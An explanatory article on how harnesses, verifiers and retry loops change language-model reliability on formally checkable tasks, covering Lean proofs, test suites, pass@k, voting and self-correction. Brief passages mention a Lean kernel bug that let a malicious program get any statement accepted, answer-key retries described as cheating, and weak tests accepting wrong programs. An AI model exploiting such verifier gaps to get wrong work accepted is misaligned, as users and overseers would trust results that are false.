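# How Harnesses and Verifiers Change the Reliability of Frontier Language Models on Formally Checkable Tasks

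## What are a harness, a verifier and a formally checkable task?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Most people use one by typing a question into a chat window and reading the answer. The model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. The software around the model, called a harness, can change this a good deal. It can send the question again, give the model a calculator or a programming language, run the code the model writes, and hold back an answer until it passes a test. The part that passes or fails an answer is called a verifier.

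A task is formally checkable when a computer can decide by fixed rules, without judgement, whether an answer is acceptable. The purest example is a mathematical proof written in a suitable computer language, and the most familiar is a program that comes with tests.

### One problem, three set-ups

One small problem is to show that 12 divides 4^(n+1) + 20 for every natural number n, starting from 0. The first three values are 24, 36 and 84. Dividing 4 by 12 leaves remainder 4, and multiplying that remainder by 4 gives 16, which also leaves remainder 4, so every power of 4 from the first onwards leaves remainder 4. Adding 20 to that remainder gives 24, which is divisible by 12. *Compile to Compress* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, includes a failed attempt at this problem by a model called Kimina-Expert.

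In a one-shot set-up, the model writes a single proof and stops. Suppose it makes the same mistake as Kimina-Expert, which argued by induction (proving a first case and then showing that each case leads to the next) but started from the exponent 0 instead of 1. Since 4^0 is 1, the remainder is 1 and the first case is false. The proof is invalid even though its conclusion is true, and a hurried reader could easily miss the error.

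A second set-up, which researchers call self-correction, sends the proof back to the model with a request to find and correct any mistakes. The model may find the error, miss it, or change a step that was already correct. Because the model receives no outside information, the user has no more reason to trust the second version than the first.

The third set-up adds an outside checker. The model writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the harness runs Lean on the file. For Kimina-Expert's file, Lean returned an error that gave both the place, "case zero", and the fault, an unsolved goal consisting of the single word False. Two other errors were more clerical. One instruction had nothing left to prove, and one step did not simplify as far as the proof needed. The harness puts the error messages into the next prompt with an instruction to fix the proof.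 A natural repair is to run the induction on n itself, so that the first case is 4^1. The process repeats with any new errors until Lean accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

Google DeepMind runs much the same loop on research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic agent in which Lean checks the draft after every turn and the model uses the error message to guide its next turn. When a round ends without a proof, the model adds a note on what it learned, and the next round starts from there. In *LEAP* (2026), when direct attempts fail, the harness prompts for a sketch that splits the theorem into smaller lemmas, and then works on each of those.

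The three set-ups can use the same model but differ in their harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, describes the harness as the layer that issues tools, manages context and determines when to stop. Sources define the term differently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the scaffold (instructions, tool descriptions, memory) from the harness (the loop that calls the model and carries out its requests), but notes that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense is more useful for questions of reliability, since a change to either part can change the result. An *evaluation* harness, by contrast, is software that runs a benchmark and records the scores.

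### Lean in three lines

Lean dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). It is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and three lines are enough to show how it treats a proof:

```
theorem good       : 1 + 1 = 2  := rfl
theorem unfinished : 1 + 1 = 2  := sorry
theorem bad        : 1 + 1 = 15 := rfl
```

Each line gives a name, then a statement between the colon and the `:=`, then a proof. The proof `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. It works on the first line because Lean computes 1 + 1 and gets 2, so both sides are the same number. On the third line, Lean reports a "type mismatch" because `rfl` is evidence that something equals itself, not that 1 + 1 equals 15. (Both sums come from Lean's introductory book, *Functional Programming in Lean*.) Longer proofs use tactics, small programs that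 each finish the current goal or turn it into simpler ones. Lean tracks the goals still open, which is why it can give messages like "unsolved goals".

The `sorry` on the middle line stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, as the Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* explains, so people can outline a long argument and fill the gaps in any order. Communications of the ACM's *Feedback Loops Guide AI to Proof Checking* describes a volunteer effort to formalize a 600-page proof this way, in which the mathematician Johan Commelin would wake up to find new parts added overnight.

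Harnesses also use `sorry`. The DeepMind agents start from a file with `sorry` where the proof should be, and they finish only when none remains. The harness in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) deletes each `sorry` before running Lean, so that Lean lists exactly what the model still has to prove at that spot. A model could submit a proof with a `sorry` buried in a supporting lemma, but a command that lists everything the theorem assumes will expose it.

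A small core program, the kernel, makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid. Tactics can be long and complicated, but they produce a complete formal proof, which the kernel checks against the statement. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), puts the kernel at about 8,000 lines of code and classes everything else, including language models, as untrusted search. The model's errors therefore cannot get an invalid proof accepted, provided the kernel is correct. However, the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so it can accept a valid proof of a faulty statement.

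### How verifiers go wrong

A verifier can be a proof assistant, a test suite, or a second language model that reads an answer and gives an opinion on it. Verifiers that apply fixed rules mechanically are called formal checkers, and a language model used as a verifier is called a model judge. Either kind can pass a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or fail a right one (a false rejection).

Programming has a well-documented case of false acceptance. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems, and counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) gave the same problems 80 times as many tests and corrected some faulty reference solutions. The new tests rejected many wrong programs that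 the original tests had accepted, and measured success fell for almost every model, by up to 19% with a single sampled attempt and up to 29% with a hundred.

False rejections usually come from a check that is too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. In a retry loop, a false rejection often only leads to another attempt. A false acceptance is more harmful because the loop stops and the user receives a wrong answer that the verifier has approved.

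A verifier is sound if it never accepts anything incorrect. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects everything is sound. A proof assistant does more, because it is designed to be sound and still accept any correct proof that someone writes out fully. But soundness is a property of the design, and the program may have bugs that break it. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding the first, with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The second was worse because it let a malicious program get any statement past the kernel, even under the strictest check that the developers recommend, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

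The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", alongside deliberate attacks, although an honest mistake in a proof differs from a program built to exploit a bug. The classification seems right for proofs from a loop that rewards any proof the checker accepts.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration of what a verifier can add, although its verifier was far from sound. The OpenAI team used GPT-3 models and a new collection of 8,500 school arithmetic problems, each taking two to eight steps. They trained one model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions for each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final number was correct. They then trained a second model on those labels to estimate the chance that a solution is right. For each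 new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one the second model scored highest.

With this verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain roughly equal to making the model thirty times larger. OpenAI reported a score of 55% on problems where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. It said the verifier helped partly because checking a solution is often simpler than producing one.

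The weaknesses remain more relevant than the scores. Some solutions reached the right number through bad reasoning but were still labeled correct, so the verifier's training data contained false acceptances. Sampling more solutions improved performance up to about 400 per problem, after which it started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a wide enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. A sound verifier would not cause this decline, because extra attempts can waste money but cannot lead it to accept a wrong answer.

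### What a pass establishes

"The answer passed the check" can mean quite different things from one task to another.

| Task | What the checker does | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Compares it with a stored key | The answer matches; the reasoning may still be wrong |
| Formal proof | Checks every step | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
| Program with tests | Runs it on chosen inputs | The outputs are right for those inputs |
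| Program with a specification | Checks a proof about the program | The specified property holds for every input |
| Plan | Simulates the actions in order | Each action is possible at its turn, and the goal holds at the end |
| Object that is hard to find | Tests the object directly | The object has the required property |

An answer key requires somebody to know the answer already, while the other checks can work on problems that nobody has solved. A key is useful for scoring a benchmark, but it can't help a person with a new question, and letting a harness retry until its output matches the key is cheating.

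Tests check a program only on the inputs someone thought to try, while a proof can cover every possible input. Freer and Subramanian note that a Lean model of Cedar, an authorization system at Amazon Web Services that decides who may open what, exposed four bugs that testing had missed. They also work through a toy version, proving that a single "deny" anywhere in a list of allow-or-deny rules always produces a denial, however long the list is.

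The last row of the table covers answers such as the factors of a huge number, which may take months to find but only an instant to multiply. It also includes counterexamples, though testing one can take a lot of work. For a problem on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open questions, Tsoukalas and colleagues had a candidate counterexample from approximate numerical calculation, which could not prove that the candidate worked. They stated in Lean that the candidate refutes the conjecture, and their agent proved it.

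### Accuracy, reliability and precision

Accuracy is the share of problems solved. Evaluators often report it as pass@1, the share solved on a single attempt, and average it over several runs when the budget allows.

Reliability is whether a system solves the same problem every time. For example, two systems could each have an accuracy of 50% on a hundred problems, but one solves the same fifty on every run while the other solves each problem about half the time. A user who learns which problems the first system can solve can rely on it for those. The second system is never safe to trust on a single try, but retrying helps it far more.

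Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) quantify the difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If p is the share of runs in which a task succeeds, its consistency is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the task always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first imaginary system therefore scores 1 and the second scores 0. A system that fails every task also scores 1, so consistency needs to be read alongside accuracy. Across 15 models released over two years, the paper's broader reliability score, which also covers robustness and predictability, improved much less than accuracy did.

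Two further measures describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass^k, which comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, is the share for which all k attempts are correct. The two can differ widely. In *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026), a test of data-analysis work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 48 tasks of one type. It was right at least once on 54% of them and all three times on 31%.

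Researchers usually draw more attempts than k and count combinations, which gives a steadier estimate. With n attempts at a problem, c of them correct, and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts from n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Ten attempts can be paired in 45 ways. If three of the attempts are correct, 24 of those pairs contain at least one correct attempt, so pass@2 is 53%, and 3 pairs contain two, so pass^2 is 7%. Pass@k counts a correct attempt even when nobody could tell which attempt it was. The verifier's job is to pick out the correct attempt so that a user can act on it.

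Precision is the share of *returned* answers that are right. It differs from accuracy, the share of all problems answered correctly, when a harness leaves some problems unanswered. A system that answers 60 problems out of 100 and gets 57 right has an accuracy of 57% and a precision of 95%. The gap can be much larger in formal proof. In May 2026, the most capable agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues built, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro with up to 3,000 rounds per problem, solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its accuracy was 2.5%, but Lean had checked all nine proofs, and human experts only had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original questions.

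## Why can checking make an unreliable model reliable?

A checker lets a harness discard a model's wrong answers, so the model has to be right only once in many attempts rather than on the first try. This can make the system more reliable without changing the model itself. The method fails when the checker makes mistakes or when the same problem makes every attempt wrong.

### Retrying with a perfect verifier

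Suppose a model proves a certain theorem on 5% of its attempts, each attempt is independent of the others, and the checker never errs. One attempt fails with probability 0.95, two in a row with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and k in a row with probability 0.95^k. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.05 of producing an accepted proof, the chance of at least one success is 64% in 20 attempts and 99% in 100. A harness that stops at the first accepted proof needs 1/p attempts on average, which is 20 in this case. The failed attempts use time and money, but the user never sees them.

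If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,000 attempts at p = 0.001 and about 30,000 at p = 0.0001. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

### Why the average success rate misleads

Benchmarks usually report an average over many problems, and putting that average into the formula can greatly overstate how many problems repeated attempts will solve. If half the problems have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0.001, the average is about 0.1, and the formula predicts that 100 attempts will solve practically all of them. In fact, 100 attempts would solve nearly all of the easier half but only about 10% of the harder half, or about 55% overall.

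*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out the correct method, which is to apply the formula to each problem separately and then average the results. If the problems' success chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts therefore leave 10% unsolved, whereas applying the formula to the average chance of 0.5 would give only 0.2%. Getting down to 1% takes 99 attempts.

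This slow decline is a power law: each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the remaining failures by roughly the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens if and only if the distribution of success chances across problems follows a power law near zero. How much extra attempts help in the long run therefore depends on how many nearly impossible problems the benchmark contains, which can't be determined from the average success rate alone.

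In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on 27% of its attempts at 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics questions. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

### The repeated-sampling experiments

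Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how much retrying without feedback could help. They sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem and found very large gains in some cases in coverage, their name for pass@k.

| Task | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
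| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| Real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |

A weaker model solved more of SWE-bench Lite through repeated attempts alone than the best single-attempt system at the time, which solved 43%. But eight Pythia models solved none of the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts each.

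These scores are an upper limit on what a user would get. The benchmark supplied the tests used to score attempts at the software bugs, but a programmer with a new bug rarely has a finished test suite for the fix. The tests were also unreliable. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, they gave different results on the same program from one run to the next. On CodeContests, Brown and colleagues ran the tests on solutions the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems, at least one failed.

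On MATH, the difficulty was picking out the right answer. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The accuracy of the best practical method for choosing an answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Even with 10,000 attempts, that method chose a wrong answer on more than half the problems, although the model had produced a correct one for nearly all of them.

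### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Let t be the chance that a verifier accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. After a rejection the harness tries again and faces the same odds. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

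The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so with p = 0.05, t = 0.9 and f = 0.02, precision is 70% whether the harness allows ten attempts or ten thousand. With p = 0.001 and the same verifier, precision is 4%. If f is zero, precision is 100% however bad the model is, and a low t only makes the search slower.

More attempts do raise the chance that the verifier accepts something. Iyengar gives the full formula: the user receives a right answer with probability precision × (1 − (1 − s)^k), where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any single attempt. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the outcomes are:

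| p | Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.5% | 1.9% | 93.6% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 51.6% | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 70.2% | 29.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 97.9% |
| 0.001 | 20 | 1.5% | 32.9% | 65.6% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 3.8% | 84.1% | 12.1% |

On the harder problem, retrying mostly produces wrong answers where there would otherwise have been no answer. Harder problems need a much stricter verifier to reach the same precision. For 95% precision, the verifier can accept at most one in 400 wrong answers when p = 0.05, but only about one in 21,000 when p = 0.001. A test suite or a model judge is unlikely to be that strict, which is why long searches for rare solutions have relied on proof assistants.

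Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this ceiling matters in practice. They used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and the enlarged set to determine whether programs were correct. In one false acceptance, a program that was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

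Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. For several of them, precision was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so even an infinite budget could not have raised them to that accuracy. This is consistent with the SWE-bench result of Brown and colleagues, who used the same tests to select solutions and to score them. As Stroebl and colleagues point out, that practice hides wrong solutions that pass the tests.

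In the same study, the best limit on attempts depended on how much harm a wrong answer did. When a false acceptance did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. When the harm was great enough, the best limit was zero. Extra attempts become less worthwhile because easy tasks are finished early, which leaves the later attempts for hard tasks, where false acceptances are more common.

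In the two-part benchmark from earlier, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.02, 83% of accepted answers are right after one attempt per problem, but only 51% are right after 100. With the same four-to-one penalty, the best limit is two attempts. The exact limits that Stroebl and colleagues found are specific to 2024 models and short programming tasks, and precision fell much more slowly for some model families. The ceiling, however, applies to any verifier with f above zero.

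The value of f depends on both the verifier and the model. Iyengar found that the HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes tend to be near misses, which are harder to catch. The stronger model can still have better precision because it makes fewer mistakes. With t = 1, a model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.31 has a precision of 97%, while one with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015 has 88%. Anyone who switches models therefore needs to measure f again.

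### Right answers reached by luck

A lucky guess can pass a check against an answer key. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for language models, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt, and a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts at the same problem.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained further with rewards for correct final answers.

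The original model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k as attempts increased, and sometimes overtook it. Other researchers had taken this pattern as evidence that such training adds no new ability. But the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on a third, which includes many physics problems.

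The weak point is that another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and inspected suspicious cases by hand, but could not check everything. Brown and colleagues had earlier hand-graded 105 solutions with correct answers to school arithmetic problems and found valid reasoning in more than 90%. Lucky guesses therefore seem to be a problem mainly for hard questions with short answers and very many attempts. The tiny model Pythia-160M reached 57% on MATH under those conditions, so its score is probably not a good measure of mathematical ability.

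### Voting, selecting and revising

Without a reliable verifier, the simplest option is majority voting, which means sampling many answers and returning the most common one. This works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time. Taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote, whereas with a perfect verifier, ten attempts would be enough to find the right answer 97% of the time. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, so it suits numbers better than proofs or long programs.

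Even when voting works, it can need far more samples than selection by a verifier. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples, while selection needs on the order of 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong answer. For a gap of 5 percentage points, that is roughly 400 samples against 20, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes a verifier that gives its highest score only to the right answer, so it describes the best case for selection.

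Real verifiers that give scores have a different weakness. The harness returns the candidate with the highest score, so as the number of candidates grows, the result depends only on how trustworthy the highest scores are. Iyengar proves this, and it explains how accuracy can fall when the harness samples more candidates, as Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 samples. This dependence also makes scores hard to transfer between subjects. Selecting among Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers by one combined score gave the right answer on 86–93% of problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same method was right about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to a model judge.

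Adding judges or models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they make some of the same mistakes. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points, since most judges accepted the same wrong answers. On GPQA, the extra calls raised it by as much as 4.8 points. Mixing attempts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 expected if their failures were independent.

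A verifier can lower the success rate when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on software bugs, a judge that filtered single attempts lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs and the harness had nothing else to submit.

Revision shows the model its failed attempt and the error message in order to raise p for the next try. If p doubled each time, from 5% to 10%, 20% and 40%, four attempts would succeed 59% of the time, against 19% for four fresh attempts at 5% each. If each failed attempt misled the model and p halved each time, four attempts would succeed only 9% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that one can construct a model that improves steadily with feedback from a verifier, but experiments are needed to show whether existing models do.

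*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026), the most careful test so far, reports discouraging results for two fairly small models. Li and Li gave each model four tries at difficult Lean theorems it had already failed to prove, and varied whether the prompt included the failed proof, Lean's error message, or both.

| Prompt for the new attempts | Qwen3.6-27B (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 problems) |
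|---|---|---|
| Fresh start with a short instruction | 45 solved | 34 solved |
| Failed proof only | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

The models tended to copy from the prompt. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced its own failed proof in 61% of attempts when the prompt included it, and in under 2% when the prompt had an unrelated proof instead. The error message helped Qwen recover, mostly where the failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean, but Qwen still did only about as well as when it started fresh.

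Longer runs did not make revision more successful than fresh attempts. Over 64 attempts at 11 problems, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs with revision and 62.8% with fresh attempts, though with so few problems, chance could explain the gap. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% with revision and 75.3% with fresh attempts, a gap that chance could not easily explain. Revision also used more input because each prompt included the history of earlier failures. For Qwen, this came to about 9,100 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, compared with 115 for a fresh start.

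Stronger models may behave differently. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested models on writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. A frontier Gemini model kept improving through repeated rounds of feedback. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, revision did no better than fresh attempts with the same amount of computing, and often did worse. Li and Li also ran Qwen with its extended reasoning switched off, so their results are weak evidence about the best current systems. Fresh attempts look like the safer default for a small model. Revision by a frontier model still needs to be compared with fresh attempts that use the same amount of computing, because a rising score over successive revisions could come from the extra attempts alone.

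### Long chains of steps

Many tasks need a long series of correct steps, and small error rates add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all 100 steps succeed with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. If a perfect checker examines each step and the harness allows up to three independent tries, a step fails only when all three tries fail. The probability of that is one in a million, so the whole chain succeeds about 99.99% of the time.

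Checking each step also takes much less work than checking only at the end. Three full runs, each checked only at the end, would succeed 75% of the time and could take 300 steps. A harness that checks each step needs about 101 steps on average, because it repeats only the steps that fail.

An imperfect checker still helps. If it accepts every correct step and one in ten wrong steps, the chain still succeeds about 90% of the time. A single very hard step lowers the success rate much more. If 99 steps each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 1% of the time, a model with three tries per step completes the chain only 3% of the time, even though the average success rate per step is 98%.

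*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that applies the idea to a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models working alone failed almost every time with more than five or six disks.

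MAKER gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, along with the current position, the previous move and a written strategy. It had no outside checker. Instead, it sampled answers for each move until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If the right move has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.999, requiring a lead of two votes at every step would give a 35% chance of completing the million moves without error, and requiring a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows only a little faster than the number of steps. MAKER used a lead of three and made no errors.

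It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. This barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Such repeated errors are the main danger to voting, and some remained, since one move took 18 rounds to settle.

The result is impressive engineering, but the task suited the method unusually well. The prompt contained the strategy, every move was about equally easy, and a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test execution rather than planning, and acknowledge that many real tasks may not split into such simple steps.

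*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle where the same voting approach fails. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, and a few moves are much harder for a model than the rest. On some of these moves, the tested models were wrong more than half the time, so voting made a wrong choice more likely. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a three-vote lead picks the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead does so only 2% of the time.

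With o4-mini, step-by-step voting succeeded in 76% of runs with 11 pieces per side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. Pushkin and Abbé's own method predicted eight moves ahead wherever simple answers disagreed, which could expose a bad move. It succeeded in 76% of runs with 13 pieces per side. Different models struggled with mostly different moves, so mixing models might help more here than it did on MATH.

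The assumption that errors at different steps are independent also fails in real work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in which models fixed software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. In the runs with a label for every step, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. After a first mistake, the models completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. Recovery was more common in software work, where failed commands and tests expose errors the model missed.

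## Can a language model check its own work, or another model's?

A model judge needs no answer key, test suite or formal language, so a harness can use one on any task that can be stated in words. In 2023, models that reviewed their own reasoning usually made their answers worse. By 2025, harnesses built on the same idea were producing gold-medal proofs for mathematics competitions. The improvement came partly from better models and partly from how many times the harness runs the judge and how it uses the verdicts. Model judges still pass many flawed proofs, and the errors they miss tend to be in the hardest steps.

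### The early self-correction experiments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a simple form of self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. The questions included GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school arithmetic problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In one version, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched a hidden answer key. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

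| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds, no key | Up to two rounds, with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, arithmetic | 91.5% | 90.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo, common sense | 84.0% | 83.0% | not tested |
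| Llama-2-70B, arithmetic | 62.0% | 36.5% | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B, common sense | 64.0% | 36.5% | not tested |

Without the answer key, accuracy fell in all eight comparisons. The smallest drops could be chance, since most of the models answered only 200 questions per test, but the drops for GPT-3.5 on common sense and for Llama-2 are far too large to be chance. On arithmetic, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one.

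With the answer key, the loop never reopened a right answer, so the model could not change it to a wrong one. The key also gave away information, because each wrong answer ruled out an option. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. A program that started with GPT-3.5's first answers and guessed among the remaining options after each wrong one would reach about 88%, and GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%. Most of its apparent skill at self-correction on this test could therefore have come from elimination. The papers on two well-known earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had reported gains from loops that used such a key.

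Huang and colleagues found two more ways in which earlier work had overstated the benefits of self-correction. First, it had used a weak initial prompt. On a constrained writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but a better initial prompt alone scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered that to 75.1. Second, it had compared methods that used different numbers of responses. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated the arithmetic problems by criticising one another's answers, they reached 83.0% with nine responses per question, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

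Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati ran similar tests on planning problems and puzzles in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024). GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own solutions and better when a sound program checked them.

### What changed after 2023

One improvement came from using a model's verdicts to choose among solutions rather than to revise them. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each question and rate each solution 50 times. The harness returned the solution with the highest average rating. It did not rewrite any solution because of a single rating, so a mistaken rating could lower a correct solution's average but could not make the solution wrong.

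| Test | One attempt | Majority vote of 200 | Best-rated of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500 questions) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140 questions) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

On one AIME question, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. The correct solution received a rating of 98%, and every solution that answered 1 received 36% or lower.

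Two details of the method mattered. Before each rating, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, which makes gaps easier to see than in a running chain of thought. When the top candidates had nearly equal ratings but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, looking for the point where they diverged. Without those comparisons, the method solved 457 of the MATH questions, slightly fewer than voting did. The top three candidates on MATH had average ratings of nearly 90%, so the ratings alone could hardly separate them. Each score comes from a single run, and there were only 15 AIME questions, but the gain on LiveBench Reasoning is hard to attribute to chance.

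Newer reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, often check their work without being prompted. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. This leaves less for a separate round of self-checking to find. But counting phrases doesn't show whether the checks affect the answer, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite analyses in which most of these apparent checks had little effect on it.

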